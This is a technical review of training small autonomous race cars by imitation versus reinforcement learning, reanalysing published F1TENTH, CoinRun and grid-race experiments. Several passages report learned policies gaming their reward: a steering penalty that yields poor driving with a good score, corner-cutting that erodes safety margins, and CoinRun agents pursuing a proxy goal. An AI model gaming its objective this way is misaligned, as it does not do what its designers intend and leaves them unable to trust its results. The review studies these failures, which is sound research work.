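V is the speed as a share of the maximum, θ the angle between the car's heading and a reference line, and d the distance from that line, scaled by the track width. The speed term is the same wherever the car is across the lane, so taking the inside of a bend adds no reward, and the offset term slightly reduces the reward as the car strays from the line. The crash penalty equals the reward for only 25 steps at full speed, so much of what deters the policy from crashing is losing the reward from further driving.

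Evans and colleagues compared several rewards on one simulated F1TENTH track. A pure-pursuit controller followed a precalculated racing line, the path of minimum curvature around the track, and the trained network could only correct the controller's steering. Each policy then drove 1,000 laps with randomly placed obstacles.

| Reward during the lap | Lap time, clear track | Lap time, obstacles | Laps completed, obstacles |
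|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the crash and lap terms | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Progress along the centre line | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Progress along the racing line | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Speed and offset, centre line | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Speed and offset, racing line | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Penalty on steering angle | 9.8 s | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

With only the crash and lap terms in its reward, the policy drives cautiously and slowly. A policy rewarded for progress along the centre line drove a fast lap on the clear track but failed on 42 of the 1,000 laps with obstacles. A policy trained with the offset reward on the same line failed on one, and was also faster with obstacles.

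The steering penalty shows that a policy can optimise a reward as written without doing what its designers intended. They hoped for smooth racing lines, which need little steering overall, but the trained car steered as little as possible at each moment, stayed mid-track and took the corners badly.

Other designers build an existing solution into the reward. *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a term that depends on how far the policy's action is from a classical planner's. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing via Trajectory Guidance* (2026) rewards closeness to a racing line in position, speed and heading, taking the target speed and heading from a point ahead. Such rewards make training easier, but they include the planner's choice of how close to the wall to drive.

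### Why trial and error covers more states

A network with random weights heads for walls at odd angles, enters bends too wide and sometimes recovers by luck. Each of these states enters the training data together with what happened next, so no expert has to say what to do there. The policy also trains on the states it reaches itself. DAgger achieves this too, but it needs repeated labelling by an expert.

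How far the data spread depends on the exploration method. In DDPG, the engineer sets the size of the noise added to each action, and it is the same on a wide straight as at the entry to a bend. SAC instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t))\big)\Big].$$

The entropy 𝓗 measures how spread out the policy's actions are, and α sets how much reward that spread is worth. The ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). With α = 0.2, if two steering angles differ by 0.1 in expected return, the better one is about 1.6 times as likely. If they differ by 1, it is about 150 times as likely. SAC therefore varies its steering widely where the angle has little effect on expected return, and less where a mistake would reduce it sharply. Hamilton and colleagues trained their car with both algorithms.

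Noise that changes at every step explores less than noise that varies slowly, because it averages out. If a car moves at 1 m/s with 0.33 m between its axles, 20 decisions a second and typical steering noise of 5 degrees, one noisy step turns it by about 0.8 degrees. After a second of independent noise, its heading is typically off by 3 or 4 degrees, or less if the policy corrects for it. Noise that stayed on one side for the whole second would turn the car by 15 degrees. Slowly varying noise therefore helps the car reach unusual states, as do varied start positions.

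Coverage also shrinks as the policy improves. A good policy rarely gets near a wall, so its new data contain few recoveries. DDPG and SAC store old experience and keep learning from it, while PPO discards it. A PPO policy that trains for a long time from one start position may therefore lose some of its ability to recover.

### Where the coverage ends

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. For a policy trained in simulation, that expectation runs over trajectories in the simulator:

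$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi^{\text{sim}}}\big[G(\tau)\big].$$

Exploration changes the actions in τ but not the start states, the car's response or the sensor model, which the simulator sets. A policy can try every possible way of steering and still never train on a dusty floor if the simulator has only one value for grip.

The simulator of Evans and colleagues uses a kinematic bicycle model, in which the tyres never slide. A simulated car with 0.33 m between its axles and a steering angle of 34 degrees turns on a radius of about 0.5 m at any speed. At 3 m/s, turning this tightly requires a sideways acceleration of about 18 m/s², nearly twice what a tyre with a friction coefficient of 1 can supply. A policy trained in this simulator can therefore rely on a manoeuvre that no real car can perform, and more training there would only make it better at that manoeuvre.

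Random actions give some protection beyond the simulator, since a small slip or a late steering response has roughly the same effect as a small steering error. To go further, an engineer has to vary the simulator. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, randomised the simulation, modelled the dynamics of the actuators and adapted the policy's architecture. Their policy then drove a real F1TENTH car with no further training and outperformed a state-of-the-art model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead with a model of the car and replans continually. Randomisation widens the range of conditions a policy is trained on, but the range is still limited, so a policy trained on friction coefficients from 0.6 to 1.0 has no experience of 0.4.

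Training on the real car removes the simulator's errors. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), this took 21 to 25 minutes per policy, and the training covered only the floor, tyres and battery used during that time.

### Optimising lap time uses up the safety margin

Training a policy to optimise lap time can reduce its clearance from walls. In a simulator without noise, passing the wall at 5 cm carries no more penalty than passing it at 1 m, because neither run ends in a crash. If the closer line is faster, training moves the car towards it.

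Suppose the car approaches a wall head-on and has to turn away, with a delay of 0.2 s between the scan and the wheels' response. At 1.0 m/s, the car travels 0.2 m during the delay, and a policy trained at that speed has learned to turn early enough. At 1.5 m/s, it travels 0.3 m, so if it then follows the same curve, its path shifts 0.1 m towards the wall. A planned clearance of 1 m shrinks to 0.9 m, but a car with a planned clearance of 0.05 m hits the wall. If the car approaches at 30 degrees to the wall instead, its path shifts only 0.05 m towards the wall, and the second car just touches it.

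Training with noise in the simulator makes the policy keep some clearance, but only enough for the simulated level of noise. If the car's sideways error in simulation has a standard deviation of 2 cm, a clearance of 6 cm fails in about 0.13% of passes. If the real error has a standard deviation of 5 cm, the same clearance fails in about 12%. Either error is negligible for a car in the middle of the lane, with 0.95 m on each side.

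The reward also determines how much risk is worth taking. With the progress reward and the figures above, all future driving at 1 m/s is worth about 5 m. A shortcut that immediately gains 0.5 m therefore raises the expected return if the crash risk is below 10%. Adding a crash penalty worth 45 m lowers that threshold to 1%, which still allows about one crash in every hundred such bends.

These problems are not unique to reinforcement learning. An imitation policy that copies a racing expert also copies the expert's thin margin. Some reinforcement-learning policies do stay away from the wall. Evans and colleagues found that all their networks kept further from the track edge than the reference line did, which made them slower in the corners. Random obstacles and the penalty for crashing may explain this.

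The results from the real car are also mixed. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, the conventional baseline controller averaged 8.62 s per lap, and three policies trained on the car averaged 7.97 s. A count labelled n_bound, presumably of track-boundary violations, was 0 for the baseline and 6 for the three policies together. Five of those six came from one policy. Another had none and averaged 8.05 s, still faster than the baseline.

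### Putting the margin back, and the price

If the reward doesn't include clearance, the engineer can add it, for example as a penalty that grows as the car nears a wall. The penalty's weight is hard to choose, because a weak penalty changes nothing and a strong one can make the car crawl or avoid a narrow gap.

Alternatively, the engineer can impose the margin as a constraint. Let c_t be 1 whenever the car is within 0.2 m of a wall and 0 otherwise, and let C be the sum of c_t over a run. The training problem becomes

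$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d .$$

A common way to solve a constrained reinforcement learning problem is to maximise E[G] − λ(E[C] − d), where G is the return and C is the quantity being limited. During training, λ rises when E[C] exceeds the limit d and falls when E[C] is below it. The engineer sets d in physical terms, and training finds the weight λ.

The constraint limits an average, so with d = 10 a policy may spend 100 steps near the wall in one run out of ten. The policy may also violate it during training, while λ is still adjusting. The constraint holds only in the simulator, so the engineer must allow for real errors when choosing the distance. In the delay example, 0.1 m covers only the change in speed.

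Keeping farther from the walls makes a lap slower. In the right-angled version of the bend above, the widest circular arc that stays 5 cm from the walls has a radius of about 7.3 m, and the widest that stays 50 cm away has a radius of about 4.7 m. The speed the tyres can hold grows with the square root of the radius, so the car with the larger margin takes the bend about 20% more slowly.

Evans and colleagues measured something similar when they changed only the reference line of the offset reward. Moving it from the racing line to the centre line raised the average lap time with obstacles from 8.8 to 9.4 s, about 7%, and cut failures from 57 laps in 1,000 to one. That is a good trade for most purposes, but the result comes from one simulated track where a path follower did part of the driving, so the balance between lap time and failures could be quite different elsewhere.

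### Memorising the training environment

A policy can score well by learning the particular environment instead of the skill. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with CoinRun, a platform game of their own design. The player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin on the far right. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train PPO policies on a fixed number of them and test on new levels from the same distribution. All policies trained for 256 million steps. These are the average scores of the larger of their two main network designs, out of about 100:

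| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| A new level in every run | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The training score hardly changes down the table, so it cannot be used to predict the failure. In a second game, where the player navigates random mazes, the gap closed only at around 128,000 levels.

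With the training set held at 500 levels, standard remedies from supervised learning all helped, such as penalising large weights or masking random parts of the image. Adding randomness to the actions helped more, whether the researchers replaced some of the policy's actions with random ones or raised its bonus for varied actions. Exploration also reduces memorising, perhaps because a fixed sequence of moves stops working when some moves are random.

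Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Closing the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. They also trained policies on levels that always came in the same order. These policies became competent at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

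A race car trained on one track from one start position is in much the same situation, because it meets the same bends in the same order on every lap. Drone-racing policies trained on a single track have crashed on new ones. The numbers of CoinRun levels can't be converted into numbers of tracks, though, because CoinRun policies read whole images with varying colours and backgrounds, while a controller that reads nine distances has much less to memorise. One track also contains many different positions.

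Later work made progress on the problem but did not remove it. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists approaches researchers had tried on Procgen, including more levels, altered images, transfer of knowledge during training and learned models of the game. It also ranks Procgen as the easiest of its benchmarks because only colours and layouts change between levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant gaps in all 16 games for algorithms such as PPO.

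### Competent driving towards the wrong goal

The policies in the CoinRun table that did badly on new levels had lost their skill, but a policy can also keep its skill in a new setting and use it for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation. They trained a policy on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When they then placed the coin at random, the policy still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

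When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the policy ran through it in all 114 cases. The network that estimates returns gave its highest estimates at the wall, so it and the policy had learned different proxies for the coin.

The CoinRun reward was correct, but the policy scored badly on it once the coin moved. A badly written reward causes a different problem, as with the steering penalty of Evans and colleagues, which produced poor driving that scored well.

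A race car could fail in the same way. If the longest laser distance points along the track on every training track, a policy that steers towards the longest distance earns as much reward as one that follows the track. On a new track with a long dead-end branch, the car drives smoothly into the branch. A monitor that checks only the distance to the wall would not detect the problem until late. If the car has only the nine distances and no route information, more training cannot fix this either, because nothing in its input identifies the correct branch.

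If the input does distinguish the goals, varied training can help. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a small share may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the true and substitute goals differ in a share α of the training levels, a policy that always pursues the substitute loses at most α in average return. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average return can therefore end with that policy when α ≤ ε.

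They propose training on the levels where the policy has the highest regret, meaning the gap between the best possible return on a level θ and the policy's own:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta).$$

A policy with the wrong goal has high regret on the rare levels that expose it, so training returns to them. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also has a return within ε of the best for any mix of the available levels.

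In three grid-world games, ordinary randomised training worked only when revealing levels made up about 10% of training levels in two games and 1% in the third. The strongest regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested succeeded at every positive share they tried, down to 0.001%. But it relied on the exact value of the best possible return, and when it had to estimate that value in the most complex game, it did worse than ordinary randomisation. The approach also assumes that the reward is right in the revealing situations and that the simulator can produce them, so someone would have to think of including dead ends in the race car's simulator.

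Predicting which goal a policy will learn is still difficult. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralisation. Two policies with different goals can behave identically throughout training, so even a complete record of that behaviour is not enough to determine which goal a policy has.

Brown and Young (2026) are more optimistic in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 policies to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, then offered each policy pairs of objects. Each policy's choices were consistent enough that, in about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object predicted which one it would reach more often. Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their maze, where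 a policy trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Such preferences therefore seem to depend on the set-up.

Brown and Young also found that goals from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. If the same holds for vehicles, retraining a race policy for each new track may not erase what it learned before, so engineers should test again for shortcuts from the old track.

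## One small race car trained both ways

A cloned policy has no examples away from its expert's line, and a policy that optimises progress tends to leave itself little room for error. To find out which weakness is worse, an experimenter has to train both methods with the same car, sensors, network and track. Hamilton and colleagues did this and presented the results at a 2022 conference on assured autonomy. Both methods have developed since, but the experiment is small enough to check every figure, and some of its conclusions look different after that check.

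### Four controllers, one network

All four controllers use the same small network, which turns nine laser distances into a steering angle. They differ in how they got their weights:

- IL clones a pure-pursuit expert that follows the centre line of a track called Porto.
- IL-3 clones the same expert from recordings on Porto and two more tracks, Walker and Barca.
- DDPG and SAC learn on Porto alone, with a reward for progress along the centre line.

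Like the two reinforcement-learning policies, IL was trained on one track at one speed. IL-3 is included because imitation can use any recording of the expert. Walker and Barca are therefore unseen tracks for every controller except IL-3.

Hamilton (2022) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, why the group cloned an expert that already drives well. The expert, pure pursuit, has to know exactly where the car is, and the group had no accurate localisation on its real track. A clone needs only the laser, so it could reproduce the expert's driving on that track, where the expert could not work. However, the published tables contain no runs by the expert, even in simulation, so they can't show how much of its skill the clones lost.

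The reinforcement-learning policies trained in Gazebo, a 3D robot simulator, for at most 45,000 steps. Every 500 steps, the group paused training and counted the laps the policy finished in 100 seconds. For each controller, they trained at least three networks from different random seeds and kept the best one.

Choosing the best clone by its error on recorded data would not have worked. Some clones with very low test and validation error could not finish a lap, while others with higher error drove better.

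### What the runs produced

In each simulated condition, every controller drove 30 runs of up to 60 seconds, and any contact with a wall or cone ended the run. Hamilton and colleagues report three measures. *Track distance* is the car's progress along the centre line, *efficiency* is that distance divided by the time taken, and *safety* is the share of runs without a collision, however far the car got.

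A car that circled on the spot for a minute would count as safe, and something like this may have happened to IL on its training track. IL had no collisions there, but its distances averaged 121 m with a standard deviation of 14 m. A single run of about 45 m among 29 normal ones would produce that spread.

The hardware tests ran each controller ten times on a 13.08 m track. Each table cell gives the share of collision-free runs and the average track distance.

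| Condition | IL | IL-3 | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto at 1 m/s (training condition) | 100%, 121 m | 100%, 125 m | 100%, 143 m | 100%, 144 m |
| Porto at 0.5 m/s | 100%, 65 m | 100%, 65 m | 100%, 74 m | 93.3%, 73 m |
| Porto at 1.5 m/s | 93.3%, 171 m | 96.7%, 179 m | 0%, 18 m | 80%, 174 m |
| Porto with traffic cones | 0%, 42 m | 0%, 41 m | 0%, 40 m | 96.7%, 183 m |
| Walker (73 m lap) | 0%, 34 m | 100%, 123 m (track seen in training) | 100%, 130 m | 0%, 63 m |
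| Barca (221 m lap) | 83.3%, 109 m | 100%, 124 m (track seen in training) | 0%, 32 m | 0%, 24 m |
| Hardware (13 m lap) | 100%, 54 m, no bumps | 0%, 6 m | 0%, 2 m | 100%, 62 m, 4.7 bumps per run |

### The distances do not fit the stated speed

A car that follows the centre line at 1 m/s covers 60 m in a minute. IL and IL-3, which copy a centre-line driver, covered 121 and 125 m at that setting. They covered 65 m instead of 30 at the 0.5 m/s setting, and 171 and 179 m instead of 90 at 1.5 m/s. Each distance is about twice the expected one. Cutting corners can't explain the difference, because the cars stay near the middle of the track.

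It seems more likely that the simulated car moved at about 2 m/s, or that the test clock ran at half the pace of the simulation, than that the software counted distance twice. In some runs on Walker, SAC reached the junction a second time, but a car at 1 m/s cannot finish even one lap of that track within the minute. Hamilton and colleagues also call 100 seconds more than enough for two laps of Porto, a distance of 115 m. Hamilton reprints the figures without comment, as does his co-author Musau (2022) in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*.

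Comparisons between controllers at one setting still hold, because the factor is the same for all of them. The hardware result is harder to interpret. On the real car, IL and SAC averaged 0.9 and 1.0 m/s along the centre line, which does fit a speed of 1 m/s. If the simulated cars were doing 2 m/s, the real car was driving at half its training speed, and the step from simulator to hardware was easier than it appears.

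### Changing the speed

Hamilton and colleagues expected every controller to stay safe at half speed, and nearly all did. SAC hit the wall in the first left turn because it turned too early while driving close to the wall. Hamilton and colleagues mention one such trial, but 93.33% of 30 runs is 28, which means two collisions.

The distances fit the text better. SAC averaged 73 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, which matches 29 full runs of about 75 m and one that ended after 20 m. Two crashes would have to happen at around 36 m to produce the same figures. DDPG crashed just after the first curve at the higher speed and reached 18 m, so a crash at 20 m would be in about the same place.

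At 1.5 m/s, the two clones crashed three times in 60 runs, SAC crashed six times in 30, and DDPG crashed in every run. That is roughly one crash every 3.5 km for the clones, every 870 m for SAC and every 18 m for DDPG.

Hamilton and colleagues explain this by the safety margin, since the clones keep to the middle of the track while the reinforcement-learning policies cut corners and drive close to the walls. The efficiency figures support part of this explanation, because in the training condition DDPG and SAC covered about 15% more track distance than the clones at the same speed setting, which requires a shorter line.

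But the group did not report clearances from the wall, and the explanation can't be complete. In the training condition, DDPG and SAC had almost identical efficiencies of 2.29 and 2.31 m/s, so both were cutting corners to a similar extent. Yet at 1.5 m/s, one crashed in every run and the other in a fifth of them. The difference may lie in how the two policies steer once they are off their line, since a steering response that settles at one speed can overshoot at another. Pushing each simulated car sideways at both speeds and watching it recover would have tested this.

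Hamilton and colleagues describe SAC as "almost as safe" as the clones at 1.5 m/s and much better in performance. Their performance comparison counts only collision-free runs, in which SAC averaged 201 m and the clones 182 m, a difference of a third of a lap. With crashed runs included, SAC averaged 174 m, between IL's 171 m and IL-3's 179 m, so it had no overall distance advantage over the clones.

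The crashed SAC runs averaged about 65 m, which is more than a lap, so at least one crashed after a clean first lap. The training rule of two laps in ten consecutive trials was meant to catch policies that do this, but it applied only at the training speed.

### Cones

None of the controllers had seen an obstacle in training. The pure pursuit expert does not react to objects in its path, so a clone can avoid a cone only if its response to walls happens to work for cones too.

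IL, IL-3 and DDPG all scored 0%, but they got past some of the cones. Their runs ended 40 to 42 m into the lap, around the last cone, and each controller's stopping point varied by less than a metre over 30 runs. The three scores therefore depend on one cone in one position. Moving it by 20 cm could have changed all of them, and repeating the run from the same start added little information.

SAC avoided the cones in 29 of 30 runs and covered more distance than it did without them, 183 m against 144 m. Hamilton and colleagues think the last cone prompted the policy to steer sooner and find a better line, but that would be a surprisingly large effect for one cone. If the car's real speed was 2 m/s, as the clones' distances imply, SAC drove about 50 m per lap on the empty track and only 39 m with the cones. Its efficiency of 2.94 m/s is close to what the clones reached at the 1.5 m/s setting,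 so a wrong speed setting in the cone runs would also explain the extra distance. This is only a suspicion, and the collision-free rate would be no less impressive at the higher speed.

### Why SAC and DDPG might differ

SAC and DDPG trained on the same track with the same reward, so those can't explain why SAC succeeded with the cones and on hardware where DDPG did not. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. DDPG's data become repetitive as the policy improves, and a network that trains on repetitive data can lose earlier skills, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. SAC's bonus for varied actions keeps adding new situations to its data.

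They did not test this. A test would need records of which states each policy visited, or a DDPG run with more noise and a SAC run without the bonus. The listed training settings also make the explanation less obvious than it sounds:

- SAC's bonus had a weight of α = 0.01. For the ideal SAC policy, a steering angle that is better by 0.1 in expected return is then about 22,000 times as likely as the alternative. SAC would have varied its steering only where the angle hardly mattered.
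- DDPG used slowly drifting noise (an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process). With the listed values (σ = 0.3, θ = 0.15) and one update per decision, its typical size is 0.57 on the network's scale from −1 to 1, or about 19 degrees of steering. That would push the car well off its line.
- Both algorithms could store a million steps, and training stopped at 45,000 at the latest. No early crash ever left the memory, although repeated laps would have made up a growing share of it.

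SAC also estimates returns with two networks, while DDPG uses one, and the learning rates differ. Any of these differences, or the random seed, could be responsible.

### New tracks

Walker is the track with the junction. IL drove straight into the corner between the two paths in every run. SAC did the same in many runs, but sometimes got through and then failed on a later pass. Judging by its average distance and the position of the junction, SAC must have got through the first time in about two runs in five. DDPG had no more experience of junctions than IL or SAC, but it completed all 30 runs without a collision. It was also slightly faster than IL-3, which had trained on Walker.

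This is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on varied data, which implies that SAC should cope better than DDPG with anything new. Hamilton and colleagues do not say why DDPG succeeded. One possibility is that a policy that stays close to one wall follows it through the junction, while a policy that balances the distances on both sides heads for the point in the middle. If so, driving near the wall helped DDPG on Walker but hurt it at 1.5 m/s, and DDPG could fail at a junction of a different shape.

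On Barca, the track with the sharp turns, the ranking reversed. DDPG and SAC crashed in every run, after 32 and 24 m on average, because they turned too early for one sharp turn or did not turn at all. IL, which had not trained on Barca either, completed 25 of 30 runs. The other five must have ended after about 31 m on average, which suggests they failed at the same turn. An explanation based on margins fits these results well, because a policy that cuts corners on a familiar track has learned where those particular corners are.

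None of the four controllers finished a lap of Barca. IL-3 covered 124 m of the 221 m track in its one-minute run, so its score of 100% applies only to the first 56% of a track on which it had trained. None of the controllers reached the remaining turns.

### From the simulator to the real car

On the real track, IL completed about four laps per run without touching the side. SAC completed nearly five but bumped along the side 4.7 times per run, or about once per lap. In all ten runs, IL-3 and DDPG drove into the side at the same spot, before finishing the first turn.

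The group allowed bumps on hardware because they didn't damage the track and would have been legal in the F1TENTH competition. In simulation, the same contact ended the run and counted as a collision. The bump counts vary so little (a standard deviation of 0.67) that every SAC run must have contained at least one. Under the simulation's rule, SAC would have scored 0% on hardware, and IL would be the only controller with a clean run. The lenient rule is reasonable for racing, but one contact per lap would rule the policy out for a delivery robot in a corridor with people.

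IL-3's failure is the biggest surprise in the experiment. In simulation it was the safest controller at 1.5 m/s and drove all three tracks without a crash, and it had trained on all the tracks IL had seen, plus others. Hamilton and colleagues suspect overfitting to the simulator, meaning that the policy learned details that hold only there. A car can stay 1 m from the left wall on their simulated tracks without hitting anything, and they believe IL-3 learned to keep that distance. On a real track with less room, it would steer into the opposite side.

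This explanation is plausible and would have been easy to check by running IL-3 in a simulated copy of the real track, or on a narrower version of Porto. The paper does not report such a test. IL copied the same expert in the same simulator and transferred without trouble, so for the explanation to hold, training on more tracks would have to make the habit stronger. Alternatively, the two networks may have differed by chance in how they responded to readings that neither had seen.

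They also say that varied data, which harmed IL-3, probably helped SAC. Both can be true because the data varied in different ways. IL-3 trained on three tracks, but always from the expert's line, so its extra recordings contained no recoveries. SAC trained on one track from many positions, including bad ones. An engineer who wants a policy to handle new conditions would want both kinds of variety, and none of the four controllers had both.

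### Does reinforcement learning win "in most scenarios"?

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning outperforms imitation in most scenarios, but with reduced safety. Whether the performance claim holds depends on the measure and the algorithm.

SAC beat IL on track distance in six of the table's seven rows, including the training condition, and lost only on Barca. DDPG beat IL in three: the training condition, half speed and Walker. So on distance, the conclusion holds for SAC but not for DDPG.

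SAC collided less often than IL only in the test with cones, and DDPG did so only on Walker. IL collided less often than SAC at both changed speeds and on Barca, and also on hardware if bumps count as collisions. It collided less often than DDPG at 1.5 m/s, on Barca and on hardware. The same table would lead someone choosing a controller mainly for its crash rate to clone a careful expert, unless the track has obstacles.

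The labels "imitation" and "reinforcement" also predict less than one might hope. Across the six conditions outside training, counting only collisions and not bumps, the collision-free rates of DDPG and SAC differ by 64 percentage points on average. DDPG differs from IL by 63 points and SAC from IL by 33. The two clones also gave opposite results on Walker and on hardware. With one network per row, it is impossible to tell how much of this is due to the algorithm and how much to the particular training run.

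The paper also recommends reinforcement learning over imitation learning for sim-to-real transfer, on the grounds that it explores a wider range of states. The hardware test doesn't support this, since one policy of each kind drove the real track and one of each kind crashed in the first turn. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to make broad recommendations from such a limited set of experiments.

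### Two differences at once

The experiment was meant to compare training methods, but the methods also had different aims. The expert that the clones imitated followed the centre line because Hamilton and colleagues wanted safe operation. The reinforcement learning reward was based only on progress, with no penalty for hitting a wall, so a policy that crashed lost only its future progress. These different aims partly explain why the clones were safer and the reinforcement learning policies were faster.

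Separating the effect of the training method from that of the driving style would take four controllers: clones of a cautious and a fast expert, and reinforcement-learning policies with a cautious and a fast reward. Hamilton and colleagues trained only the cautious clone and the fast reinforcement-learning policy. Other work gives some idea of the missing two. In *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, which uses a simplified racing game, copying an expert that was optimal for speed produced much riskier policies than reinforcement learning did. In the simulated F1TENTH races of Evans and colleagues, the policy rewarded for staying near the centre line failed far less often than the one rewarded for staying near a racing line. These results come from different set-ups, so they cannot directly replace the missing experiments, but both suggest that the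 line a policy learns to drive matters at least as much for safety as how it is trained.

Hamilton and colleagues expect that penalising distance from the centre of the track would make their reinforcement-learning policies more robust, even on new tracks, but they did not test this. The penalty would probably help on Barca, where the problem was cutting the corner. It might well hurt on Walker if DDPG's success there depended on staying near a wall, and it would make a cone in the centre of the track harder to avoid.

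### The best of three

Keeping the best of at least three networks shows roughly what a method can achieve but hides how often it fails. If only half of all training runs produced a usable policy, the best of three would still be usable seven times out of eight, while an engineer who trained and deployed a single network would have an even chance. Hamilton makes a related criticism in the next chapter of the same thesis, that studies of safe reinforcement learning "cherry-pick the best training runs". For his own study there, he trained 880 policies, used ten seeds per set-up and averaged the results.

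Choosing the best policy also tends to favour the method whose outcomes vary more, since that method is more likely to produce a very good run. Reinforcement learning is known to depend heavily on the seed. The published results do not show that DDPG and SAC varied more between seeds than the clones did, but if so, the selection helped them more.

Anyone repeating the cloning would also have to guess how the networks were trained. The thesis describes using the Adam optimiser until the validation error stops falling, but its list of settings gives stochastic gradient descent for 100 epochs. These details could affect which network comes out best, because low error is a poor guide to driving.

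### What has changed since 2022

The comparison used a basic version of each method. For imitation learning, this was behaviour cloning without the corrections that DAgger collects. *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing* later found that interactive methods outperform traditional imitation on scaled race cars. Basic behaviour cloning can still do well on a wide track at low speed, as it did here.

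Reinforcement learning has changed more. DDPG and SAC trained on one track at one speed in a fixed simulator. Czechmanowski and colleagues report that their policy, trained in a randomised simulator, beat expert human drivers on a real F1TENTH car. They believe it is the first reinforcement-learning policy to do so in radio-controlled car racing. The failures of DDPG and SAC in 2022 are therefore evidence about narrow training and shouldn't count against reinforcement learning in general.

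Hamilton and colleagues recommend run-time assurance for safety after training, whichever method produced the policy, and members of the group have since tried it on the same kind of car. Musau used a run-time monitor with a cloned policy and a SAC policy with this same network. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) tests the approach with a path follower, a gap follower and an imitation policy.

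## Comparisons in a grid race and in indoor navigation

In the F1TENTH experiment, the clones copied a cautious driver, while the reinforcement-learning policies earned reward only for progress. In a study of a simpler race, by contrast, the expert drives as fast as possible and the reward includes a penalty for crashing.

### A race on squared paper

*Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) uses Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game, in which a car moves between the cells of a grid. At each step, the policy changes the car's horizontal and vertical speeds by −1, 0 or 1 each, which gives nine possible actions. The car then moves in a straight line at its new speed. It wins if it reaches the goal line and loses if it hits a wall or leaves the map. In the noisy version, the road is wet and the chosen change has a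 10% probability of having no effect.

The policy receives 15 numbers: its position and speed (four numbers), the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal. All the neural networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, and the group trained them in three ways:

- For behaviour cloning, A*, a search algorithm that finds shortest paths, labelled about 100,000 states with the best action. The group tried six ways of choosing the states, including random positions and speeds.
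- DAgger started from such a clone and added another 100,000 labelled states over 20 rounds.
- Reinforcement learning used DQN, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a discount γ of 0.99.

Gros and colleagues report the best network of each kind. They had 120 saved networks to choose from for cloning, 120 for DAgger and only eight for reinforcement learning, so the selection favoured imitation. Each test consisted of 10,000 games, with the same start states for all the policies. Gros (2021), in *Tracking the Race*, his master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the exact shares of games won, rounded here:

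| Start | Acceleration | Cloning | DAgger | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start line, at rest | Always works | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Start line, at rest | Fails 10% of the time | 48% | 64% | 99% |
| Random position, at rest | Always works | 57% | 92% | 100% |
| Random position, at rest | Fails 10% of the time | 48% | 77% | 99% |
| Random position and speed | Always works | 43% | 60% | 65% |
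| Random position and speed | Fails 10% of the time | 34% | 45% | 60% |

These policies crashed in every game they did not win. In the last two rows, some games probably cannot be won, because the car starts too fast and too close to a wall.

### Good choices, bad driving

The group also compared individual decisions with the expert's. The cloned network chose an optimal action in 95 to 99% of cases, DAgger in 85 to 93%, and reinforcement learning in 68 to 78%. This ranking is the reverse of the ranking by games won, so choosing a policy by its open-loop score on recorded states would have selected the one that won the fewest games.

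The rate of fatal actions, those after which a crash is unavoidable, is just as misleading. From random positions at rest, 0.65% of the clone's choices were fatal. Assuming a game lasts ten moves, that rate would lose about 6% of games. The clone lost 43% even when the acceleration always worked, which over ten moves corresponds to about 5% fatal choices per move. It must have chosen much worse in the states it drove into than in the test states.

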